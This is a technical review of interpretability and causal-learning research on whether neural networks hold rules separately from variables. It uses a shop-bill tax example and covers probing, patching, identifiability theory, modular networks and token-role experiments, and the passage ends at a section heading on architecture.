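# Whether neural networks learn separate, reusable rules relating variables

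## What it means for a network to hold a rule separately from its variables

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through many multiplications and additions. A training procedure finds the numbers the network multiplies by, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs match a set of examples. The trained network may translate or do arithmetic even though nobody wrote code for those tasks, so researchers have to find out afterwards how it does them.

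One question is whether a network holds rules. A variable is a quantity or role that can take different values, such as a distance, a price or "the first item in the list". A rule is a relation, held by a network, that fixes or constrains one variable given others. In this report, "causal mechanism" means the process in the world that the rule is about. A network may represent the variables of a problem well without having a distinct part for the relation between them.

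### The parts of a network

Weights are numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. Activations are numbers that the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change from input to input. In an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the program's memory while it runs.

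A network computes in layers, each working on the activations that the previous one produced. A single unit within a layer is a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes many that respond to several unrelated things. It also describes many variables that lie along a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted mixture of neurons. A set of such directions spans a subspace, which may involve many neurons.

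Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

At any depth, the stream is the token's starting code plus everything the layers so far have added. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the others and adds a mixture of their information to that token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, transforming what is already in its stream. A rule need not follow these architectural divisions, and may occupy one head or small parts of twenty layers. A module is a part of a network with its own function, whether a designer put it there or a researcher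 found it after training.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a transformer that others had trained on photographs, using simple drawings of black squares and rectangles, until it counted the shapes without error. Ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight in the network, which makes it difficult to change only one rule.

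### Price and tax

Take a network that works out shop bills. Its inputs are a quantity, a unit price and a tax rate, and its output is the total to pay. Two rules lie behind the bill:

price = quantity × unit price

tax = rate × price

The total is the price plus the tax. Four notebooks at 3 each have a price of 12. With a tax rate of 10%, the tax is 1.20 and the total is 13.20.

The network represents the variable "price" if some of its activations vary regularly with the price, with one pattern for 12 and another for 20. It holds the tax rule if its weights produce the right tax for any price and rate it receives. Olah illustrates the distinction with the line of code y = x + 5, which a reader cannot understand without knowing what x and y are, while x and y get their meaning from the operations that use them. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio,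 2020) describes variables as the volatile part of knowledge and mechanisms as the stable part. It also notes that people can readily name position and velocity but struggle to explain the intuitive mechanisms that connect them.

A change in a variable is easy to mistake for a change in a rule. If the government raises the tax rate from 10% to 12%, an input changes but the rule is still that tax equals rate × price. If the government exempts the first 10 of every purchase, the rule changes, and tax becomes rate × (price − 10), or zero when the price is below 10.

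Two networks can both handle ordinary bills correctly but compute the total differently. The stepwise network has one part that multiplies quantity by unit price, another that multiplies the result by the tax rate, and a third that adds the two amounts. The direct network maps the three inputs to the total, with no intermediate step that corresponds to the tax. It may have learned a good approximation of quantity × unit price × (1 + rate), or it may rely on heuristics, many narrow shortcuts that together imitate the general rule on familiar inputs. Both networks give 13.20 for the notebooks, and testing them on more bills of the same sort would not distinguish them.

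The exemption shows the difference between the two networks. In the stepwise network, someone rewrites only the tax part. The notebooks now carry a tax of 0.20, and the total falls to 12.20. Two notebooks, priced at 6, carry no tax, so their total falls from 6.60 to 6. The direct network has no separate tax part to rewrite. Its totals are too high by 1.00 on the first bill and 0.60 on the second, and the size of the correction depends on the price, which this network never works out. Someone has to retrain the whole calculation, including the price rule. If the new training bills cover only stationery, a patchwork may well keep charging the old tax on furniture.

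Philosophers of language had already noticed that behaviour can fit a rule without being guided by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes Quine's example of boys at two Danish schools, one teaching English from a grammar modelled on Latin and the other from a modern grammar. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so both fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies a related distinction to language models. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule. It meets a stricter condition if a single internal cause produces all the cases covered by the rule, rather than a separate memorised cause for each. Behaviour may not reveal which kind of system it is, but intervention can, because altering a common cause changes all the cases, whereas altering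 one memorised pair changes only that case.

Real networks can also produce identical output while being organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and each neuron's contribution can also be viewed as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution, and the other was conventionally trained on the finished image. The evolved network was close to what Kumar and colleagues call unified and factored, meaning that it represented each regularity once and separately from the others. The conventionally trained network split single concepts into disconnected pieces that interfered with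 one another. This is a very small case, and the evolved network's wiring had also evolved, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference. It is still a hypothesis that large models have the same disorder.

### Three tests

A rule is separable when an identifiable part of the network carries it, so that a researcher can remove that part without damaging other rules. Ablation means removing or zeroing a part to see which abilities are lost. If a researcher ablates the tax part of the stepwise network, the network stops computing the tax but still computes prices correctly.

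A rule is reusable when the same part of the network applies it in every place, for every value and in every task where the rule holds. For example, the same part would calculate the tax on food and furniture, on small bills and large ones, and for requests for the tax alone as well as for the total. This is close to Budding's single internal cause.

A rule is independently revisable when someone can change it and all its consequences without changing other rules. For example, after a tax exemption takes effect, the tax and the total must both change while the price stays the same.

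A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it has two copies of the tax rule, one for food and one for furniture. Ablating both copies removes the tax but leaves the prices intact, so the rule is separable. But it is not reusable, and an editor who finds only the food copy will leave the tax on furniture unchanged. Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem in arithmetic. If a network uses one set of parts for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, learning a better method for calculus does not improve its arithmetic in physics.

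Suppose that a network uses one block of neurons for all its multiplication, when calculating both prices and taxes. The block is fully reused, since it serves every item on every bill. But ablating it would destroy the network's ability to calculate prices as well as taxes, and adapting it to a tax exemption would make the prices wrong. This is poor organisation if the experiment is testing for a tax rule, but not if it is testing for a multiplication rule. Experimenters therefore have to say what counts as one rule before they can interpret damage to a related ability.

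Revision can fail even when removal and reuse both succeed. For example, a network might have a single tax part that serves all goods and that a researcher can ablate cleanly. In training, the tax never exceeded a fifth of the price, and the part that adds up the total happens to cap the tax at that level. A new law then makes the tax five times rate × price. The revised tax part correctly gives 6 on the notebooks, but the cap limits the tax added to the total, which comes out at 14.40 instead of 18.

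### Why reading out a variable is not enough

Much of what researchers have reported about variables inside networks comes from probes, which are small separate models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A probe's success shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but it shows nothing about the rule that uses the variable.

If the tax rate is 10% on every test bill, the total is always 1.1 times the price. One probe can then recover the price perfectly from the direct network's total by dividing by 1.1, and another can recover the tax by dividing by 11, even though the network has no step that computes either. A more powerful probe, with layers of its own, can also learn to calculate the price itself by multiplying the quantity and unit price, which are both in the input. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes, along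 with a control in which the same probe has to learn random labels, to measure how much of its success comes from its own capacity.

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Huang and Chang tested this on their shape-counting network with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the image patches containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations didn't change the answer. Probes did poorly in the middle layers, yet copying one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang saw this pattern across 20 pairs of images in one small network, which shows that probing and patching can give different results but provides little evidence of how often they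 do.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reported that removing a property that probes decode well does not necessarily hurt a model's performance much. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that ablating features a probe shared with the model changed the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information twice and use the second copy.

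Proof that a network uses a variable does not show whether it has a separate rule for using that variable. Patching a price of 20 into the stepwise network while it processes the notebooks changes the total to 22. The same patch also produces 22 in a network that computes the price and then multiplies it directly by 1 + rate, with no tax step. These results show that both networks use the price, but only an intervention on the tax calculation itself can show that the first network has such a calculation and the second does not.

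### What depends on the answer

The most common reason given for wanting separate rules is generalisation to new cases. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks to complete patterns of three tokens, in which the third repeats either the first or the second. In some training sets each token filled only one of the two roles, so a network could succeed by memorising which token goes where. All the networks compared were close to perfect on familiar data. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained this way on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those trained on a larger vocabulary still answered correctly. But some kinds of generalisation don't require separate rules. A direct network that had found quantity × unit price × (1 + rate) exactly would give the right answer for any quantity. It would fail only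 if one of the rules changed, or if a new task needed the tax without the price.

More practically, someone who corrects a model's mistakes about tax wants to leave everything else unchanged. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage behind them, and it might be impossible to change one without the other. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that engineers can analyse, modify and reuse the components of ordinary software one at a time, but mostly cannot do this with neural networks. They also warn about how people check such repairs, because two classifiers with similar test accuracy can still differ considerably on inputs near the border between two classes.

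Olah expects modularity to make a network easier for people to understand, but argues that understanding depends first on variables with coherent meanings. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, and a program whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables is far harder. Goyal and Bengio, by contrast, think deep learning has made much progress on representing high-level variables and needs much more on reusable functions that relate them. To encourage such functions, they propose additional inductive biases, meaning preferences for some solutions over others that fit the same data.

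The evidence on whether networks have such rules comes from several kinds of work. Theorists study when training could find separate rules. Some researchers train small networks on data whose rules they chose, so they know what a correct internal account would look like. Others study existing models by ablating parts, patching activations or splitting the weights into simpler pieces. Editing experiments bear most directly on revision, because researchers change a stored relation and then check what else changes. Some designers build the modules in from the start, which shows how much separation a network keeps when it does not have to discover it.

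## Theory: why rules might be kept separate, and when training can find them

The idea that knowledge consists of separate rules comes mainly from cognitive scientists, who asked how people apply a rule to something they have never encountered, and causality researchers, who asked what stays the same when one part of the world changes.

### Rules that apply to any value

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the mind performs operations over variables. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, restate the argument using the English past tense. A speaker who hears the made-up verb "blicket" for the first time readily produces "blicketed". A stored list of verbs and their past tenses would have no entry for "blicket", but a rule that adds "-ed" to a variable, the verb stem, works whatever stem the variable contains. Marcus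 called such a rule a universally quantified one-to-one mapping, because it covers every value of the variable and gives each value its own output.

Marcus doubted that the usual multilayer networks could learn such rules when they spread a variable over many input units. One of his examples was copying binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. If every training number is even, the last input is always 0. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activation passing through it, so the weights from that input never change, and the network does not learn to copy a final 1. People would describe the task as one rule, but the network learns a separate rule for each digit, so it does not reuse what it learned from the other digits on the last one.

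Chuma and colleagues think the criticism applies unchanged to today's networks, because adding parameters does not add an operation over variables. That seems too strong, since the copying failure depends on how a network shares its weights, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token. Goyal and Bengio interpret attention as a form of variable binding, in which a head processes whichever items match a query, though they still thought these networks lacked discrete types and firm assignments of items to roles. Li and Webb's results also count against a blanket claim, since their networks trained on a larger vocabulary handled tokens that swapped roles.

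### Mechanisms that change one at a time

The causal argument comes from Judea Pearl's work and from *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017), a textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf. Take a set of variables x1 to xn, and let the parents of a variable be its direct causes. If no variable causes itself through a loop, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

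p(x1, …, xn) = p(x1 | parents of x1) × … × p(xn | parents of xn)

Each factor describes one causal mechanism. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, as Goyal and Bengio present it, intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one gives no information about another. The variables can still be strongly dependent. On a shop bill, a high price usually comes with a high tax, but knowing the tax law gives no information about how the shop sets its prices.

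Probability theory alone does not determine which version of this product is causal. In Goyal and Bengio's example of altitude and temperature, one version multiplies the probability of an altitude by the probability of a temperature at that altitude. The other multiplies the probability of a temperature by the probability of an altitude given that temperature. Both can fit the same measurements perfectly, but only the first predicts what an intervention will do. For example, it predicts that carrying a thermometer up a mountain will lower its reading, and that cooling the thermometer will not change its altitude.

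Causal independence is a reason to want rules that can be separated and revised independently. It gives little reason to reuse them, because a standard causal model has separate parameters for every factor, even when two factors follow the same law. Goyal and Bengio therefore propose splitting knowledge into abstract variables and reusable functions that describe how the variables interact. For example, they want networks to learn a version of "If John is hungry, he looks for food" that applies to any hungry human. Similarly, the same laws of motion should apply to two balls of different colours and masses. In 2020, they judged that work on such functions lagged behind work on variables, but they did not measure this.

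Goyal and Bengio also doubt that one factor per variable is the right unit. A voucher and a delivery charge may both affect the total on a bill. The causal product puts both into the single factor for the total, so changing the voucher rule means changing a factor that also contains the delivery charge. Goyal and Bengio prefer smaller units that each relate a few variables. Such units can also describe quantities that constrain each other, such as voltage and current.

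### Small changes and the speed of adaptation

In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that when the data change, usually only a few of the underlying mechanisms have changed. Goyal and Bengio defend a similar assumption by arguing that an action happens at one place and time, so it can directly affect only a few high-level variables. They add that people can often explain a change in a single sentence. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the choice of variables. For example, switching off a lamp changes only one variable if the variables describe the objects in a room, but it changes almost all of them if they are the pixels in a photograph of the room.

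In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) turned this assumption into a training signal. If the parts of a model match the mechanisms in the world, a small change in the world should require only a small change in the model, so the model should adapt quickly. A learner could then use speed of adaptation to help choose between causal structures.

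Their simplest case has two variables, where A causes B and each takes 10 values. The distribution P(A) has 9 free numbers, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. The conditional distribution P(B | A) has 9 free numbers for each value of A, or 90 altogether. The reversed model, P(B) × P(A | B), also has 9 + 90 = 99. The two models differ in how many of these numbers they must update after a change:

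| What changes in the world | Causal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| How often each value of A occurs | 9 | 99 |
| How B depends on A | 90 | 99 |

An example with rain and umbrellas shows why more numbers must be updated in the reversed model. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a neighbour carries an open umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The umbrella is then open on 26% of days, and the chance of rain when it is open is 69%. If the climate changes and it rains on half of all days, only one number in the causal model changes, from 20% to 50%. In the reversed model, the chance that the umbrella is open rises to 50%, the chance of rain when it is open rises to 90%, and the chance of rain when it is closed rises from about 3% to 10%. All three numbers change even though the neighbour's habits have not, because each depends on both those habits and how often it rains.

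Bengio and colleagues trained both models on plentiful data, changed P(A) at random and let the models adapt to new examples one at a time. Over 10,000 runs with 10 values per variable, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and both models eventually reached the same accuracy. To learn the causal direction, they used a single number s, the learner's belief that A causes B, and adjusted it after each short episode to reduce

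−log[s × L(A→B) + (1 − s) × L(B→A)]

Here L is the probability that a model assigned to the new examples as it adapted to them. Minimising the expression that contains L shifts belief towards the model that predicted the examples better during adaptation. Starting from 0.5, s approached 1 within 500 episodes.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found a gap in the parameter-count argument for this result. Standard bounds on the speed of stochastic gradient descent, the training method used here, generally depend on the squared distance between the starting parameters and the best parameters for the new data, not on how many parameters need updating. Le Priol and colleagues proved that when the cause changes, this squared distance is at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the causal one, where K is the number of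 values each variable can take. This supports the original finding.

This guarantee does not hold when the effect changes. In simulations with 20 values per variable and uniformly random starting distributions, the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect, but the causal model adapted faster on average when the cause and effect changed equally often. With sparser starting distributions, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect.

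The changes to the effect in these simulations were drastic because they made B independent of A, as if the neighbour in the umbrella example started deciding by lottery. The result therefore disproves the claim that the causal model always adapts fastest, but it does not show how often the claim fails after a milder change in P(B | A). It also means that quick fine-tuning is weak evidence that a trained network has learned a separate rule, since the network may have started close to the new solution. Both models had separate tables from the start, so the experiments compared two ready-made divisions of knowledge and did not test whether training would create such a division in one large set of weights.

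### The same predictions with different variables

So far the learner has observed A and B directly. A network that receives pixels or words must find its own variables, and a poor choice can obscure rules that would be simple if written in other variables.

Suppose a lake has two species of fish. The first halves in number every year and the second doubles. Writing z1 and z2 for this year's numbers and z1′ and z2′ for next year's, the rules are:

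z1′ = 0.5 z1

z2′ = 2 z2

Now describe the same lake by the total, u = z1 + z2, and the difference, v = z1 − z2. The rules become:

u′ = 1.25u − 0.75v

v′ = −0.75u + 1.25v

With 40 fish of the first species and 30 of the second, the total u is 70 and the difference v is 10. The original rules predict 20 and 60 fish next year. The new rules predict a total of 80 and a difference of −40, which is the same prediction. Data on fish numbers therefore could not show that one description predicts better than the other.

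Then the second species starts to triple each year. In the original description, a single 2 becomes a 3. In the other description, all four coefficients change:

u′ = 1.75u − 1.25v

v′ = −1.25u + 1.75v

A learner that updates coefficients separately now has four coefficients to learn instead of one, and while learning them it may worsen its predictions for the first species, whose growth has not changed. However, the rule for the second species still exists in the mixed description. The whole revision adds 0.5 × (u − v), which equals z2, to u′ and subtracts it from v′. An editor who knew this combination could change the second species' rule without affecting the first's. Similarly, a rule in a neural network may be separable along some direction in activation space even though no single neuron or weight carries it.

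*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version of this example, with random noise and an outside action. Its two models have different hidden variables and different causal links but produce identical observations. In one model, the hidden variables may all influence one another over time, while the action affects only one of them. In the other, each variable depends only on its own past, but the action can affect them all. Each model is simpler in one of these respects, so a simplicity criterion has to cover both the links among variables and the links from the action to distinguish between the models.

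Mixing also removes the adaptation signal. Bengio and colleagues considered a learner that receives A and B only after an unknown rotation. If the learner's variables are an equal mixture of the two, at 45 degrees, models of the two causal directions adapt equally fast. The researchers therefore trained the rotation angle and the estimate of the causal direction together, and the angle converged to a correct solution. This learner had to find only one number to recover the variables, whereas a network that processes images has to learn a far more complicated transformation.

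### What it takes to rule out mixtures

A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, apart from harmless differences. Renaming the two species or counting fish in hundreds is harmless because each rule remains separate, but replacing the two populations with their total and difference mixes the rules together. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent hidden variables are not identifiable in general when the observations are an arbitrary nonlinear function of them, so any guarantee of identifiability needs further assumptions.

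Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, assume that each hidden variable depends on few others. Their method learns the variables together with a graph of the links between them, and penalises links. Describing the lake by its two species takes two links, one from each species to its own future, while describing it by their total and difference takes four, so the penalty favours the species.

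Their theorem guarantees the right variables, up to order and rescaling, only under demanding conditions:

- The learned model reproduces the true distribution of observations exactly, which in practice requires unlimited data and successful training.
- A smooth, reversible function turns hidden states into observations, apart from noise.
- Hidden variables influence one another only across time steps, never within the same one.
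- Each variable follows a suitable type of distribution, such as a Gaussian with fixed variance.
- The influence of past states and actions varies enough from one situation to another.
- The learned graph has no more links than the true graph.
- Each variable has a pattern of links that singles it out from the others.

Their example for the last condition is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. The tree's position depends only on its own past. The robot can run into the tree, and the ball can bounce off both the tree and the robot. Each object's pattern of links distinguishes it from the others. The same holds for any set of variables that all depend on their own past, as long as no two influence each other in both directions. If the ball could also move the robot, this simple guarantee would no longer apply.

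The fish rules fail the condition on variation because the growth factors are always 0.5 and 2. A preference for few links still favors describing the fish by species, but only because the two species' growth factors differ. If both species doubled every year, their total and difference would double too, so describing the fish by total and difference would also take two links.

The theorem also connects identifiability to sparse mechanism shifts. The learner may know that an intervention took place but not which variables it changed. Suppose three interventions each change a different pair of three variables. Any two of the interventions have exactly one changed variable in common, so the learner can identify each variable from the two interventions that change it. This works if the interventions have strong enough effects and the learner prefers explanations in which each intervention changes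 few variables.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, in which a random network turned 10 hidden variables into 20 observed ones. Most competing methods recovered only mixtures of the hidden variables, from which a linear formula could reconstruct the originals. With a suitable penalty on links, their method separated the variables much better. The penalty usually helped even when the data broke one of the assumptions, but it helped less. It did not help on data that had links over time but too little variation.

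In the 2024 paper, Lachapelle and colleagues dropped the requirements on the type of distribution and the pattern of links. When the links do not single out every variable, the theory predicts which variables may stay mixed. It still does not cover variables that influence each other within a time step.

These theorems show when data and a preference for few links between hidden variables can determine those variables. They do not show that ordinary training would put each rule in its own part of a network, because the method gives every hidden variable its own transition function from the start. The guarantees also do not cover ordinary next-word training, which has no explicit penalty on links between hidden variables.

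### Gradient descent with and without modules

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) studied what gradient descent does when a general rule and item-by-item memorization both fit the data. They used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. These networks can only compute linear functions, but the equations for their training have exact solutions.

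In their example, an agent must reach one of eight objects. Three inputs describe the object's size, shape and colour, each coded as +1 or −1. Further inputs act like serial numbers, and each is on for only one object. Some outputs are left or right turns that depend on the features, and others stand for a memorised behaviour unique to each object. The network can compute the turns from the features, the serial numbers or a mixture of both. Jarvis and colleagues call the mapping systematic only if the turns depend entirely on the features and the features do not affect the memorised behaviours.

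A network that learned from features alone would need few examples. Three randomly chosen objects determine the feature rule 57% of the time, and four determine it 91% of the time, whereas learning from the serial numbers requires all eight.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that an ordinary network, whose inputs and outputs all connect through the same hidden layer, never learns a fully systematic mapping on any dataset of this kind. The features and serial numbers both correlate with the correct turn, and gradient descent gives weight to both. When each object has three features and one serial input, all of equal strength, their equations imply that eight ninths of each turn comes from the relevant feature and one ninth from the serial number.

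Jarvis and colleagues then divided the network into modules. Giving the turns and the memorised behaviours separate hidden layers was not enough, because the serial numbers could still influence the turns. The network became systematic only when one module connected features to turns and a separate one connected serial numbers to memorised behaviours. Putting even some of the memorised outputs in the wrong module removed the benefit. Gradient descent therefore found the systematic rule only after someone had worked out which inputs and outputs belonged to it. This fits earlier reports, which they cite, that the parts of modular designs such as Recurrent Independent Mechanisms can become dependent on one another.

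However, a mapping can fail this strict definition and still generalise well. Suppose the ordinary network trains on seven of the eight objects until it makes no errors. The eighth object's serial input was never on, so its weight stays near zero, and the network's output for that object comes from the features alone. That output works out to about 0.83 times the correct value, which is still a turn in the right direction. The serial numbers have weakened the general rule, and they would weaken it further if there were more of them or their signals were stronger.

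Jarvis and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on images of three handwritten digits side by side. Each network had to name each digit separately and identify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. Across ten runs, a network that used shared layers for both tasks learned the separate digits more slowly and generalised worse on them than a network with two parallel streams, one for each task. The split network's error on the separate digits fell almost to zero on both training and test images. The experiment confirms that one task can interfere with another inside shared layers, but it does not test the effect of serial-number inputs, because both streams received only the image.

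### Does ordinary training find programs anyway?

The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* is more optimistic about ordinary training. It proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a combination of small steps that each use only a few inputs. If so, networks might learn general rules without anyone designing modules for them.

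The essay's clearest evidence is a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network was trained on only a fraction of the possible pairs, about 30% in the example given. It first memorised them and did no better than chance on the rest. With further training, it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly. By then it represented each number as a position on a circle and added numbers by combining angles. Memorisation had already produced correct answers for the training pairs, so something other than accuracy on those pairs must have favoured the general method.

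The essay's second case is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers traced its car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which used detectors for simpler shapes. The same edge detectors helped recognise wheels, faces and buildings.

The theoretical part of the argument is that networks can represent compositional programs with relatively few parameters. A big enough network can approximate any continuous function, but for arbitrary functions the number of parameters may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If a small circuit of simple logical steps can compute the function, however, a reasonably small network can too. Some functions built up step by step also need exponentially more parameters in a shallow network than in a deep one. These results do not establish whether gradient descent will find such compact representations, and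 the essay acknowledges that its examples do not show that it always does.

Modular addition shows that a network without designed modules can find a general procedure. This does not contradict the theorem of Jarvis and colleagues, which covers linear networks on data where serial numbers and features can both contribute to the output. The two cases also show that "simple" can mean having small weights or being a short program. According to the essay, the addition network was trained with heavy regularisation, which discourages some solutions, often by penalising large weights. Such a penalty would not remove the serial numbers from Jarvis and colleagues' example. To produce one turn using the feature alone, a network with no hidden layer needs a single weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. Using both the feature and the serial numbers gives one weight of 8/9 and eight weights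 of 1/9, with a sum of about 0.89. The penalty is therefore lower for the mixture, although the feature rule is a much shorter program.

The evidence for programs is also weaker evidence for separate rules than it may seem. The addition network had only one task, so its success cannot show whether a network would keep two rules separate. InceptionV1's edge detectors are reusable, but removing one could impair recognition of many different objects, just as removing the multiplication block could disrupt calculations of both prices and taxes.

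*Deep learning as program synthesis* answers the objection that most networks look disorganised inside by comparing them to a microprocessor. Someone who disabled a games console's transistors one at a time would struggle to find the program, because one transistor may help to keep the score, draw a character and play a sound. Messy neurons are therefore compatible with an orderly program at another level. But a patchwork of heuristics would also be expected to produce messy neurons, so the comparison answers the objection without providing evidence that networks contain such a program. Even if they do, a rule is not yet separable in the sense used here if nobody can locate it.

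Even a strict preference for short programs would not always produce separate rules. In the shop-bill example, the stepwise calculation and the direct formula, quantity × unit price × (1 + rate), each take two multiplications and one addition. If a network is trained to output only totals, a preference for short programs therefore doesn't favor the version with a separate tax rule. If it must also output the tax, the stepwise version is shorter because it already calculates the tax as a step towards the total. A fair test of the program-synthesis argument would therefore be to train ordinary networks on several tasks that share some rules but not others, then alter one rule and check the rest.

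## Networks trained from scratch on data with known rules

A researcher who writes the rule behind the training data can check a trained network against it. If a program generates millions of shop bills with tax = rate × price, the researcher can compare the network's answers with the true tax on bills unlike any in training and search its activations for the tax. The researcher can also change one property of the data, such as the number of different goods, and train again from random weights, so any consistent difference between the networks has a known cause. Nobody can run these tests on a language model trained on text from the web, because nobody has a list of the rules behind the text.

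Researchers have looked for rules in networks trained this way on patterns of tokens and on the orbits of planets. In both cases, the networks made nearly perfect predictions without necessarily having learned the rule that generated the data.

### Swapping roles in a pattern

Li and Webb gave their networks one complete pattern and the start of a second with the same form. The tokens were arbitrary, but if they were words, a prompt might be "cup key cup, hat pen". The first pattern has the form ABA, so the right answer is "hat". After "cup key key, hat pen", where the first pattern has the form ABB, the right answer is "pen". Most of the networks were transformers with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, the size of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

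A right answer does not reveal whether a network represents the roles A and B separately from the tokens that fill them. Li and Webb tested this by swapping the role while leaving the tokens alone. They recorded the activations at the third token in 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, and averaged each set. Since the tokens matched, the difference between the averages reflected the third token's role. They then took new ABA prompts and changed the activations at the third token, in every layer at once:

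new activations = old activations − ABA average + ABB average

The prompt is still "cup key cup, hat pen", but if the swap works, the answer changes from "hat" to "pen". The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the answer changes to the one the opposite rule requires. A high flip rate means a single vector represents the role, whichever tokens the prompt contains.

Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

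| What they varied | Flip rate with little diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% (all tokens) | 98% (no tokens) |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | Close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (two rules) | 95% (ten rules) |

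The low flip rate with 200 examples is unsurprising, because those networks memorised their training data and did badly on new prompts. The other low flip rates are more informative, because those networks answered new prompts well. If "cup" only ever plays role A, the network can infer the rule from seeing "cup" in third place, without comparing it with the earlier tokens. Networks trained entirely on such tokens scored near the ceiling on new prompts of the same kind, with a flip rate near zero. Even with no tokens tied to roles, a network with a vocabulary of 100 had a flip rate of only 5% when its accuracy reached 95%. High accuracy on new examples is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the same mechanism for all tokens.

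The vocabulary comparison gives the clearest evidence that diversity matters, because every network in it trained on 2 million prompts, so a larger vocabulary added variety without adding data. The comparison between two and ten rules is harder to interpret because the patterns also became longer. The ten rules used patterns of five tokens, such as ABABA and ABCCC.

A network with a low flip rate might still follow the rule. The swap relies on an average, so it would fail if the network represented role A differently for every token. Such a network would not have the single reusable representation of the role that the swap is meant to detect.

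Li and Webb also traced the mechanism in one transformer. Three attention heads in an early layer linked the third token to the earlier token it matched, much like the "symbol abstraction heads" that Webb and other colleagues had found in Llama 3 70B, a large language model. Copying these heads' outputs between prompts with opposite rules shifted the answer. Later layers appeared to use the role to select one of the last two tokens. When probes were trained on one rule and tested on the other, their predictions matched the tokens' roles in the first five layers and the correct answer from the eighth layer on. The evidence for this selection step is weaker than the evidence for the heads because it comes from probes and projections of the activations.

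### Why the general mechanism can come late

The flip rates for small vocabularies depended on when Li and Webb measured them. With 50 or 100 tokens, networks first reached high accuracy without the shared role representation. The flip rate rose sharply after much more training, although accuracy had little room to improve by then. With 50 tokens, the rise came after about 6.5 times as many training steps as the network needed to become accurate.

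In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn argues that patchworks tend to come first because a large network can fit the same data in many ways, and gradient descent, which makes small adjustments, tends to find narrow fixes before general rules. Once those fixes have removed the errors, the training objective does little to make the network reorganise. Freeborn therefore expects a general rule to replace a patchwork only if the data contain a simple regularity and something in training favours simple solutions. In the modular addition experiment described earlier, weight decay, which penalises large weights, favoured simple solutions. Without it, according to work that Freeborn cites, the network keeps its memorised answers indefinitely.

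Li and Webb's results fit the first half of this account better than the second, because their networks moved from a narrower solution to a shared one but trained without weight decay. They did use dropout, which switches off random activations during training and may discourage some fragile solutions. The late change therefore does not need weight decay, though it may need some other pressure.

A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the early phase. On the 50-token task, its flip rate was already 96% when it became accurate, compared with 0% for the large network at the same point. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. However, it took longer to become accurate, so the large network gave better answers early in training.

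### Does the architecture matter?

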